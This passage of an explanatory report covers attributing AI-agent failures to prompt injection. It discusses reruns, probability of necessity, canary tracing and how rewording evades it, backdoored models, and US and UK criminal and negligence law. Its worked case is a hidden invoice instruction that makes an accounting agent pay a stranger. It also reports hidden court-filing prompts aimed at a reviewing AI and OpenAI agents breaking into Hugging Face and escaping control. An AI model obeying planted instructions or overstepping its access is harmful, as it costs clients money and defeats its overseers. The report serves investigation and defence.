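Fourteen benign cases are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. If the true rate were 19%, a sample of that size would still show no false alarms about one time in 20. The test also stops at its first step when no violation recurs, so benign cases without a violation are easy for it to get right. The paper's appendix describes six versions of the experiment, each with a different set-up. The researchers reported the sixth, the first to meet all their targets. Two of the earlier versions had each produced one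 false alarm. The 25 attacks used only eight planted documents in total. The method will probably do somewhat worse on new cases.

The three attacks the test missed all involved gpt-oss-20b and health records. That model kept disclosing patient identifiers after the planted document was gone, apparently because earlier sessions had filled the store with clinical vocabulary. When a model makes errors even without the attacker's text, the test finds no cause, although the text may have made the errors more frequent.

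As with leave-one-out scores, two planted texts can hide each other's effect. An investigator can remove documents in groups, but each extra document doubles the number of possible groups. Copies of a planted text in the agents' own summaries cause the same problem. Chen and colleagues observe that one successful path is enough to prove an attack, but proving recovery means covering every place from which the influence could return.

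The test can also flag an honest text, such as the client's email approving the week's bills, so the investigator should keep testing after the first hit and read every text the test flags. Three-run votes also hide partial effects. An email that raised the chance of a wrong payment from 5% to 40% would usually fail the first step, so counting the results of more runs gives a better answer.

### What a fair rerun needs

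Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames an agent's history for a failure should test the claim with a rerun and measure how faithfully the rerun restores the original situation. To show why, they used a fixed script, with no language model, that calls tools which sometimes fail at random. They saved the script's state at 24 points, restored five copies of each, and compared the copies with the original run from that point on.

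The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when the tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the script's position in its sequence of random numbers. Reruns can therefore all agree with one another and still differ from the incident. None of the differences changed the script's final result. Similar differences might not affect a payment either, but an investigator cannot assume so.

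An investigator may be unable to repeat a run exactly when the model is hosted on a provider's servers. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that such a model's answers can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding depends on how many requests the provider processes together. In that case, the investigator has to compare how often an outcome occurs over many runs.

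The comparison also needs a control in which the original action is replayed unchanged. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well AI models could repair another agent's failed run by replacing one action. Each run was restored to the moment before that action, and the replacement was compared with a replay of the original. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points more than the replay did. Without the replay, the models would have received credit for runs that the agent would have completed on a second try anyway.

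The accounting service's placebo would be an ordinary invoice of about the same length as the hostile one. If the service deleted the email instead, the agent would have no bill to pay, so the payment would stop whether or not the hidden instruction had caused it. The service would also have to simulate the bank, or each rerun could lose another $100,000.

Canale and Soulis caution that an action can repair a run without correcting what originally caused the failure. Similarly, a list of approved recipients would stop a payment to a stranger regardless of what prompted it.

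### How likely it is that the email was necessary

Suppose the investigator restores the agent's context to the moment before it read the email and runs it 40 times, 20 with the hostile email and 20 with the ordinary invoice. In these invented results, the agent sends money to a stranger in 16 of the runs with the hostile email and 1 of the runs with the invoice.

The client wants to know about one payment, not about averages. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity for such questions. Here it is the probability that the payment would not have happened without the email, given that the email was present and the payment did happen. No run can both contain the email and lack it, so experiments usually give only a range for this probability. If p₁ is the payment rate with the email and p₀ the rate without it, then

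- **lower bound** = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, or zero if that is negative
- **upper bound** = (1 − p₀) / p₁, or one if that is greater than one

With rates of 0.80 and 0.05, the lower bound is (0.80 − 0.05) / 0.80, or about 94%, and the upper bound is 100%, so the email was very probably necessary. If the agent had paid a stranger in 15 of the 20 runs without the email, the bounds would be 6% and 31%, and the investigator would then examine the model, the notes and the rest of the set-up.

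The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The reruns resemble the incident.** The model version, standing instructions, tools and notes are the same, and the agent does not behave differently because the bank is simulated.
- **Only the email differs between the two groups.** The investigator can arrange this in reruns. A comparison of past days with and without hostile emails would be weaker, because attackers may prefer busy days.
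- **The counts are close to the true rates.** With 20 runs in each group, the 95% confidence intervals are about 56% to 94% with the email and 0% to 25% without it. Combining the least favourable ends gives a lower bound of only 56%.

The lower bound holds even if a hostile email sometimes prevents a wrong payment. If it never does, the probability is exactly 94% at these rates.

Averages can hide a cause that works in only some situations. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) gives an example in which a suspected cause makes the outcome rarer overall but much more common in one subgroup. As a result, in at least 60% of the cases where both occurred, the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. If the agent treats large bills differently from small ones, the investigator should analyse them separately.

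American courts have used a similar calculation in claims about disease. When an exposure more than doubles the risk, the lower bound exceeds 50%, which corresponds to the civil standard of "more probable than not". In 2004 a federal court in California required people who blamed breast implants for their illness to prove a doubled risk. In the invented reruns, the email multiplies the risk by 16.

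### Changing the model and the permissions

The investigator can keep the hostile email and change something else in the rerun. Shah describes reruns that alter what the agent reads and others that replace the model from a chosen step onwards. The service can also change what the agent is allowed to do. The table adds invented results for both.

| What the investigator changes | Payments to a stranger in 20 runs | Lower bound on the probability that the original condition was necessary |
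|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | Not applicable |
| An ordinary invoice replaces the hostile email | 1 | 94% |
| A more resistant model replaces the original | 2 | 88% |
| The agent can pay only approved recipients | 0 | 100% |

The three percentages can add up to about 281% without contradiction because the loss needed all three causes. The attacker wrote the instruction, the model followed it, and the service's permissions let the money leave. An investigator who had to choose between "attack" and "model fault" would leave out part of the explanation.

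These percentages cannot be used as shares of responsibility. Shah explains that when a failure requires two errors, testing them one at a time makes each look fully responsible. Shah's method avoids this double counting by using Shapley values. In a simulated failure with two equal causes, it gave them 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of 0.91. Shah has checked the method only on simulations of this kind. Applying it to the accounting case would require results for all eight combinations of email, model and permissions. Even then, the shares would describe effects on the chance of a payment, while legal responsibility also depends on who was careless.

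The result of replacing the model depends on which model replaces it. Testing a model released after the incident could show that developers have since reduced the weakness, but the service could not have used that model at the time. With tighter permissions, the agent might still request the payment in 16 runs and have it rejected each time. If the investigator records requests and completed payments separately, the results will show that the original permissions allowed the loss but did not influence the agent's decision.

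Some tools that read only the trace can also report several causes. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes one that lists a primary cause and any secondary ones, such as a poisoned tool or a planning error. Such a list can suggest which reruns to try, but it cannot replace the reruns.

### Tampered weights and hidden triggers

A backdoor could make the removal test misleading. Suppose someone has altered the model so that a common phrase on an invoice triggers a payment to a stranger. The payment stops when the investigator removes an honest supplier's invoice, so the invoice appears to be the cause. The investigator should suspect the model because the invoice, though necessary for the payment, contains neither an instruction to pay a stranger nor the stranger's account number.

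The investigator could next run the same context on a clean copy of the same model version. If someone had altered only the service's copy, the clean copy should not make the payment. If the backdoor came from the developer's training data, every copy would have it, and the clean copy would make the payment too. The investigator could then remove the invoice's phrases one by one to find the trigger.

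Trying an unrelated model may also help. Many models can follow an injected instruction because it is an ordinary request, and the planted policies in *The Misattribution Gap* affected all five models tested. A hidden trigger should work only on models that have the backdoor. But if the other model does not make the payment, it may just be better at resisting injections.

The developer can investigate further. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list comparing versions of the weights, measuring the model's internal activity and checking directly for backdoors, none of which a service that rents the model can do.

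Reruns can separate the effect of a text from the effect of a model, but they cannot show whether a model's fault was accidental or deliberate. The misaligned model in the theorem's proof would behave the same whether careless training or sabotage had produced it. Only evidence such as the training data or records of who changed the weights could show which it was.

### The Trojan defence

Courts have heard a related argument, the Trojan defence, for more than 20 years. The defendant accepts that a computer was used for a crime but says malicious software on it was responsible. The name comes from the Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as a useful one. Brenner (2004) traces the defence to several British cases in 2003.

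In the best-known Trojan defence case, prosecutors accused 19-year-old Aaron Caffrey of an attack that crippled web-based systems at the Port of Houston in 2001. Caffrey accepted that the attack came from his computer. According to Pinsent Masons' *Trojan defence convinces UK jury*, he argued that other hackers had used a Trojan to launch the attack and plant evidence of it on his machine. Investigators found no trace of a Trojan, and Caffrey replied that it had deleted itself. The Register's *Caffrey acquittal a setback for cybercrime prosecutions* (2003) reports that the jury took three hours to acquit him.

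In two other British cases, experts did find Trojans. SCL's *Driving a Trojan Horse and Cart through the Computer Misuse Act* reports that prosecutors dropped charges against Julian Green over 172 indecent images after experts found 11 Trojans on his computer. Karl Schofield was cleared over 14 images after prosecutors accepted that a Trojan had put them there. Finding a Trojan does not prove that it downloaded a particular image, just as finding a hostile email in the mailbox does not prove that it caused the payment. But criminal prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a plausible alternative explanation can be enough to end a case.

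The defence has a mixed record in the United States. CERIAS's *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases* mentions an accountant named Pitts, who was acquitted of tax evasion after he blamed a virus for changing his documents, though it had supposedly left his clients' alone. *Technical SODDI Defenses* (2014; SODDI stands for "some other dude did it") reviewed ten years of American cases and found that such defences had largely failed in criminal trials but had been more useful in civil copyright cases.

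At the accounting service, an employee accused of ordering the $100,000 payment might blame the hidden instruction in the email. The investigator could run the agent once without the employee's message and once without the email, to see whether it still makes the payment. Caffrey's jury had no comparable test, because nobody could rerun a program that had supposedly erased itself.

The service or the developer might also blame the attacker when the client sues. The possibility of an attack would carry less weight in a civil claim than in a criminal trial, but the hypothetical rerun results would be strong evidence that the email was a cause. They would also show that the payment depended on the model's weakness and the service's permissions.

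## Identifying attackers and prosecuting them

Reruns can show that the hidden instruction caused the accounting service's agent to pay the stranger, but not who wrote the instruction. The agent's trace doesn't identify the writer either, because it records the text the agent read but not where it came from.

An email has a sender's address, and the mail servers that carried it may have kept records, though the attacker may have used a stolen mailbox. Text on a web page is often harder to trace, because people can post comments under invented names and delete them before an investigator looks. If the malicious text has spread between assistants, investigators have to trace it back through each victim. Delay also makes tracing harder, because the mail provider may no longer have its logs for an email that poisoned the agent's notes months earlier.

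The money may be easier to trace than the text. The stranger needed a bank account to receive the $100,000, and police can ask the bank who opened it, although fraudsters often pay other people to open accounts for them.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) accepts that investigators can solve individual cases by combining platform records, server logs, payment trails and court orders. It is concerned about the number of cases, because each needs its own investigation across several organisations and agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can reconstruct them.

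### Tracing an agent to its owner

The attacker may also be using an agent, for example to send false invoices and answer questions about them. The victim sees the agent's messages but not the account behind it. The vendor, meaning the company that hosts the agent's model, has logs linked to its customers' accounts but cannot tell which session produced the messages. Chocron and colleagues propose to connect the two with a canary, a distinctive piece of content that the agent will read and pass to its model. Their protocol has four steps:

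1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places canaries where the agent will read them and notes the time.
2. It sends the canaries and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. A vendor that finds matches ranks them. It can then warn or suspend the account holder, or pass the candidates on for investigation.

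In the accounting case, the police could reply to the false invoice and mention an invented reference number. If an agent read the reply, the number would probably appear in a vendor's logs.

In tests where nobody tried to remove exact codes like this, the vendor's search found every one that the researchers had put into a conversation or into a server's responses during a hacking exercise. Some codes on web pages disappeared when another program summarised the page for the agent, so their position on the page mattered.

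An attacker who expects canaries can have a program reword all incoming text, which destroys exact codes. The researchers instead use properties of the content in such cases, such as a caller's mood or a web page's layout. Each property is common on its own, so the authorised body secretly picks k properties from a list of n, and the vendor reports sessions that contain at least m of them.

Suppose the attacker knows the list and removes s of its properties from everything the agent reads, without knowing which k are in use. The attacker escapes if at least k − m + 1 of the chosen properties are among those removed, which has the probability

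P(escape) = Σ C(s, j) × C(n − s, k − j) / C(n, k), for j from k − m + 1 to k

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 30 properties on the list, five in use and three needed for a match, removing half the list gives the attacker a 50% chance of escape. To be certain, the attacker would have to remove 28 of the 30, and the agent needs much of that information to do its work.

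The tests used 200,000 artificial conversations, a large sample of real web pages, and an agent that attempted 15 hacking exercises. The table gives results for five properties.

| Content (properties needed for a match) | Marked sessions found, no evasion | After general rewording | After rewriting aimed at the listed properties | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (4) | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
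| Conversations (3) | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises (4) | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

A conversational scammer who knew the list of properties could therefore avoid detection most of the time. Using more properties makes this harder. With nine, the vendor still found 84.7% of marked conversations after targeted rewriting. The rewriting also doubled the length of the messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them. A scammer could instead refuse every conversation that might contain canaries, but at one strict setting that meant abandoning 84% of ordinary conversations.

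Even a low rate of false matches can produce many innocent suspects. If a vendor had 10,000 conversations active in the time window, a rate of 1.5% would produce about 150. A stricter setting reduced the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 suspects, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. The detection rates for web pages and hacking exercises may be too high, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the detector more text to analyze.

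The protocol also fails if the attacker runs a model on their own computers, if the vendor keeps no logs, or if the agent has stopped reading messages by the time anyone investigates. Even a correct match only identifies an account, which the attacker may have opened with a stolen identity.

The protocol also does not identify the author of an injected text. If investigators used it on the hijacked accounting agent, it would lead them to the accounting service, whose identity the client already knows.

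The search also intrudes on customers' privacy. The vendor has to keep logs that link conversations to accounts, and to search for properties it has to run a classifier over the conversations of everyone active at the time. The vendor runs the search itself, so the police would not see unrelated conversations, and ordinary customers would not have to register their agents. But the vendor keeps each request secret from the account holder, so a wrongly matched customer may have no chance to object before the vendor acts. Chocron and colleagues recommend that vendors accept requests only from authorised bodies, keep records for audit, and review each match before acting on it.

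### Whether planting text counts as "access"

If the police find the attacker, a US prosecutor would probably consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It applies to "protected computers", which in practice include almost any computer connected to the internet. Four of its offences could be relevant.

| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove | Difficulty if the attacker only planted text |
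|---|---|---|
| Section 1030(a)(2)(C) | The defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded authorised access, and obtained information | The attacker never logged in, and the agent had permission to |
| Section 1030(a)(4) | The defendant gained such access knowingly and with intent to defraud, furthered the fraud and obtained something of value | The same |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(A) | The defendant knowingly caused the transmission of a program, information, code or command, and so intentionally caused damage without authorisation | The agent's own decision comes between the text and the damage |
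| Section 1030(a)(5)(B) | The defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and recklessly caused damage | The attacker never logged in |

Victims can also sue under the Act. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a civil claim for unauthorised access requires at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

In *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a student essay in the *Cornell Policy Review*, Khanna argues that these definitions do not cover indirect prompt injection. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. A person who may open a file does not break the Act by using it for a bad purpose, but a person who enters a closed area does. An attacker who plants an instruction on a web page does not enter any closed area. The agent that follows the instruction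 may enter several, but it has permission to do so and cannot form a criminal intent. On a strict reading, the attack can therefore succeed without anyone exceeding their access.

The law professor Ido Kilovaty reads the Act more broadly. In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024), Kilovaty argues that the restrictions on what an AI system will produce are a gate in the *Van Buren* sense, so a user who deliberately gets past them with a crafted prompt has gained access without authorisation. On this view, the answer counts as information obtained even if the model composed it on the spot, and the odd wording of such prompts can be evidence of intent. Kilovaty's longer article, *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), treats the same conduct as exceeding authorised access and proposes prosecuting only the serious cases.

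Kilovaty is writing about users who type prompts into a chatbot, so the argument does not apply directly to a stranger whose text an agent happens to read. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney, examines different types of prompt injection under the Act. Kilovaty also acknowledges an objection based on the work of the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who distinguishes a real barrier from a mere speed bump. Training makes a model likely, but never certain, to refuse a hostile instruction, so a court might decide that the training is only a speed bump.

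Khanna and Kilovaty both compare prompt injection with SQL injection, which Kerr considers plainly illegal. The comparison weakens Khanna's conclusion. In a typical SQL injection, the website, not the attacker, logs in to the database with its own valid password, and the attacker's text makes the website misuse that access. If the website's permission does not protect that attacker, the agent's permission should not automatically protect the author of a hidden instruction.

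The comparison with entering a computer is closest when the attacker targets a particular system and takes something from it. An attacker using the EchoLeak flaw, for example, would have sent an email to a chosen company and received its confidential data. The comparison is weaker for a hostile sentence on a public page that any agent might read. If planting text for an agent to read always counted as access, the canaries in Chocron and colleagues' protocol would count too, and the police would need to show that they had authorisation.

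Section 1030(a)(5)(A) avoids the problem because it does not require access. Khanna doubts that ordinary language is a "program, information, code, or command", but an email seems to be at least information. The investigator's reruns would help prove that the email caused the agent's action. Damage would be harder to prove in the accounting case, because the Act defines it as impairment of data or systems. An instruction to delete the client's records would fit that definition much better than an instruction to send money.

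Khanna proposes that Congress extend "exceeds authorized access" to cases where someone makes an authorised system act outside its user's objectives. That would cover the hidden instruction, but it might also make the 31 companies that Microsoft found planting recommendations in assistants' memories criminally liable, unless Congress also required harm or fraud.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, considered who "accesses" a website when an agent visits it. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025,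 and in March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from the site.

The appeals court lifted that order because Amazon was unlikely to win under the Act. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Because only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, the court held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The Act punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

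The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerns only a temporary order, and the case continues in the district court.

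The decision does not settle who accesses a computer through a hijacked agent. An attacker's lawyer could argue that the accounting service was the user and accessed the bank with its own permission, so nobody broke in. But Perplexity's users chose both the site and the task, whereas the service never asked its agent to pay a stranger. A prosecutor could use the court's reasoning to argue that, if an agent is a tool, the attacker was the person using it when it made the payment.

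California's computer-crime law may suit that argument better. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's view that the state law concerns "the person accessing or causing the access". The court used this phrase to reach the same result for Perplexity, but it is more plausible to say that an attacker who hides an instruction causes what the hijacked agent does.

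The decision also gives AI companies only limited protection. The court wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence. Cooley and Ropes & Gray advise that the result might change if an AI company's own servers contacted the website directly, as they would if the agent ran entirely on them.

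### Fraud and the British offences

For a false invoice, fraud may be an easier charge than hacking. The US offence of wire fraud covers using electronic communications between states or countries in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, with intent to defraud. The prosecutor does not have to prove access to a computer. The invoice was a false demand for the client's money whether a person or an agent read it, although the defence might argue that nobody can deceive a machine.

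The UK's Fraud Act 2006 expressly addresses the defence that the accused deceived only a machine. Under the Act, a person can commit fraud by submitting a false statement to a system or device that responds to communications, even if no human is involved. The prosecutor must still prove dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss.

Fraud charges are less useful when the attacker wants only to delete files or disrupt a business, but Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 could apply to some of those cases. Its basic offence, in section 1, is to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. This wording fits a hidden instruction better than the American wording does, because an attacker who makes an agent search a mailbox has caused a computer to perform a function. Section 3 covers unauthorised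 acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about doing so.

### A sanction for a hidden instruction

A limited search found no criminal prosecution for planting an injection, and no civil judgment against anyone who used one to hijack another party's agent. The nearest case is *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, in which a Connecticut court punished a litigant on August 6, 2026. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes it as apparently the first US decision to sanction an injection aimed at a court.

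Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself, filed motions containing white text on a white background that instructed any AI reviewing them to agree with his arguments and grant requests the clerk had denied. Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. noticed the unusual white space while reading the documents on paper. The court found that the hidden text was not an isolated case, according to EDRM's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026). SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that the judge called it "serious litigation abuse" and withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically.

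The case avoided the two main obstacles to a prosecution. Elliott had filed the documents in his own lawsuit, so nobody had to trace their author. The judge relied on the good-faith certification that court rules require and did not have to decide whether hiding text counts as accessing a computer.

### Criminal intent when there is no attacker

When an agent breaks into a computer on its own, investigators may know which company ran it and still be unable to prove a crime. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like a criminal indictment if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". That substitution matters legally because an employee can intend to break in, while the Ninth Circuit has held that an agent is not a person under the Act.

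The prosecutor would therefore need to prove intent by the company or its staff. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Justice Department policy requires evidence that defendants knew at the time the facts that made their access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he would not use the Act in its current form for such cases.

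Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, disagrees. In his view, only the first company to experience such a break-in could claim not to have known that its agents might do this. Repeated incidents do make a claim of ignorance harder to believe. But a company can know that its agents might break in somewhere without knowing that they are breaking into a particular system, and knowing only the general risk looks more like recklessness than intent.

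Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, suggest in *AI Gone Rogue* that recklessness may be enough. They argue that a company could be liable under section 1030(a)(5)(B) if it turned off safeguards and tested a capable hacking model with a route to the internet. But in that section recklessness applies only to the damage. The prosecutor must still prove that the defendant *intentionally* accessed the computer without authorisation, which is the point in dispute.

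The cases they cite do not remove this difficulty, because both defendants meant their software to reach other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had not chosen to send its agents to Hugging Face. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers. The program caused more damage than he intended, but he had designed it to enter other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, a court let a claim proceed over a remote software update with unintended effects, but Porsche had chosen to send the update to the cars.

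*Amazon v. Perplexity* would probably not help OpenAI on the question of access, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own test and no outside user was directing them. Proving intent would remain the main obstacle to prosecution. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if staff had learned of a break-in while it was happening and let it continue.

Cohen and colleagues also note that an executive order of June 2, 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order can change which cases prosecutors pursue, but they must still prove the same elements of each offence.

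British prosecutors would face a similar problem. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the section 1 offence requires an intention to secure unauthorised access, and identifies a possible gap in the law where a company negligently or recklessly releases a system that causes harm. Section 3 does not clearly fill that gap, because it covers recklessness about the damage but still requires the defendant to know that the act is unauthorised.

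Public authorities can also bring civil claims, many of which do not require criminal intent. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing practices. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the suit covers the Hugging Face intrusion and alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped its control more than 80 times.

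## What the deployer answers for

With the attacker out of reach, the accounting service's client will probably sue the service first, because the service chose the agent and gave it access to the client's money. In negligence, the client has to prove duty, breach, causation and a kind of loss that the law compensates, but not criminal intent.

### Duty and breach

Defendants often argue that they had no duty to protect anyone from somebody else's crime. Robertson's *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others* calls this one of two powerful defences in such cases. The defence would not help the service much, because the service had agreed to handle the client's money and its own system sent the money away. It would be stronger against someone who had no contract with the service, such as a supplier whose bank details the hijacked agent had leaked.

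The service breached its duty if it took less care than a reasonable accounting firm would have. The law firm FKKS expects courts to examine how a company chose its AI vendor, tested the agent, monitored its outputs, kept people involved and responded to incidents. The client's main complaint would be that the agent could pay anyone without an employee's approval.

American lawyers often explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour after other companies' workers had adjusted its mooring lines, and its own attendant had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand held that the barge's owner should bear part of the loss. On Hand's reasoning, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

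B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose the service makes 6,000 payments a year, 300 of them to new recipients, each check by an employee costs $5, and 20 hostile invoices arrive each year. These figures are invented. If each hostile invoice has a 0.2% chance of success, the single-attempt rate for Claude Opus 5 on Anthropic's fixed benchmark, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 4%.

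| Precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of losing $100,000 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | $0 | 4% | $4,000 |
| Approval for new recipients | $1,500 | 1% | $1,000 |
| Approval for every payment | $30,000 | 0.5% | $500 |

Requiring approval for new recipients costs $1,500 and avoids $3,000 of expected loss, so the service was careless not to require it. Checking every payment would cost another $28,500 and avoid only $500 more, even if employees stayed attentive through 6,000 checks.

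The answer depends heavily on P, which nobody knows precisely. If only five hostile invoices arrived each year, requiring approval for new recipients would avoid about $750 of expected loss and would no longer be worth its cost. If the model were easier to fool, approval would be worthwhile again. Judges usually ask juries what a reasonable person would have done rather than giving them a formula, but the two sides would still argue about these quantities.

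The service could be negligent even if other accounting firms give their agents the same freedom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole trade can fall short of reasonable care. FKKS expects the standard for AI agents to rise as good practice becomes established, which means that limited oversight that seems reasonable now may later count as negligent.

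### Causation and damage

The client must show that the service's carelessness was a cause of this particular payment. In the hypothetical reruns, the payments stopped once the agent could pay only approved recipients, which would be strong evidence that the broad permissions were a cause. The hidden instruction was also a cause, but a negligence claim does not require the defendant's conduct to be the only cause.

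It is harder to prove that requiring an employee's approval would have prevented the loss, because the client has to show that the employee would probably have noticed the problem. Some failings did not contribute to the loss. Poor logging, for example, may have been careless, but better logs would not have stopped the payment.

The loss is $100,000, minus anything the bank recovers. American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases and limit the parties to claims under their contract. Many states make exceptions for professionals who handle a client's finances, and the client could also sue for breach of contract.

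### The stranger's crime

The other defence Robertson identifies is that the criminal's act intervened between the defendant's carelessness and the harm, and so relieved the defendant of liability. Robertson compares this to the reaction of the "man in the street", who would blame the mugger and not someone who was merely careless.

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, limits this defence. Under section 448, a defendant whose carelessness only created the opportunity for a crime is usually not liable, unless the defendant should have realised that someone might take that opportunity. Under section 449, the crime does not prevent liability if its likelihood is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

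The Michigan Supreme Court quoted both sections in *Johnston v. Harris* (1972), where a robber had attacked an elderly tenant in the unlocked, poorly lit entrance of a Detroit apartment building. The court reversed a judgment for the landlord. Locks and lights are partly meant to keep robbers out, so a landlord who carelessly fails to provide them cannot escape liability just because a robber came in.

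Approval for new recipients similarly guards against anyone who tries to trick the agent into paying a stranger. If a court finds that the service was careless not to require it, the attacker's crime will probably not break the chain of causation.

The crime might break the chain of causation if the service's carelessness was unrelated to the risk of attack. Suppose the service had planned to switch the agent off at weekends to save computing costs but forgot, and the hostile email arrived on a Saturday. The oversight would be one cause of the payment, but the plan was not meant to prevent attacks.

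A similar rule applies when the later act is careless rather than criminal. Under section 447 of the Restatement, which the Supreme Court of California has applied, another person's negligence does not relieve a defendant of liability if the defendant should have realised that the person might act that way. If the connector's supplier had carelessly let an attacker take over its publishing account, the service could not use that lapse as a defence if the service should have expected it.

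### What public warnings change

Both sections depend on what the service should have foreseen when the agent made the payment. By December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned publicly that prompt injection might never be eliminated, and in October 2026 Sublime Security described an invoice-fraud campaign very similar to the accounting case. An accounting firm could hardly call such an attack unforeseeable after that report. The claim that it was unforeseeable would be more plausible for a payment made in early 2025.

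Liability also depends on how specific the prediction has to be. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that a user cannot predict which steps an agent will take, and a developer cannot predict which error a model will make. The law professor Anat Lior has argued that foreseeing such failures as a class is enough. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care but objects that it does not settle how to divide the fault among several parties. In the accounting case, a general prediction may be enough to make the service liable, because requiring approval for new recipients would stop the payment whatever the wording of the hidden instruction.

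Kajunju argued to Johnson that repeated break-ins undermine a claim of ignorance. That argument is stronger in negligence than in criminal law, because in negligence it is enough that the defendant *should* have known. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), after hackers had broken into a hotel company's systems three times. The court said that calling the second and third attacks unforeseeable would be especially implausible.

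The warnings also help the service's case. If nobody can make a model immune to injection, a successful attack does not by itself show that the service was careless. But the same warnings advised deployers to limit what a fooled agent can do, and the service had not done that.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, civil defendants may not argue as a defence that AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the law, presents it as a way to ensure accountability.

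Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may present evidence of another person's or entity's comparative fault. According to a California Legislature analysis (2025), late Senate amendments clarified the bill's effect on such defences and evidence. The law also does not make anyone liable without fault, so the client would still have to prove negligence.

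The service may therefore argue that a stranger hijacked its agent, because that is a claim about causation and the stranger's fault, but it may not escape responsibility by arguing that the agent made the payment by itself. If the wrong payments almost stop when the task is rerun without the hostile email, the service has good evidence of a hijacking. If they mostly continue, blaming the attacker would be unconvincing, and the service would have to show that it had taken reasonable care.

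Courts may find some arguments difficult to classify. A service might argue that nobody could have foreseen the model's error. The law allows this as evidence about foreseeability, but it amounts to saying that the AI acted unpredictably, which is close to an argument the law forbids.

### Comparing the AI agent with a human one

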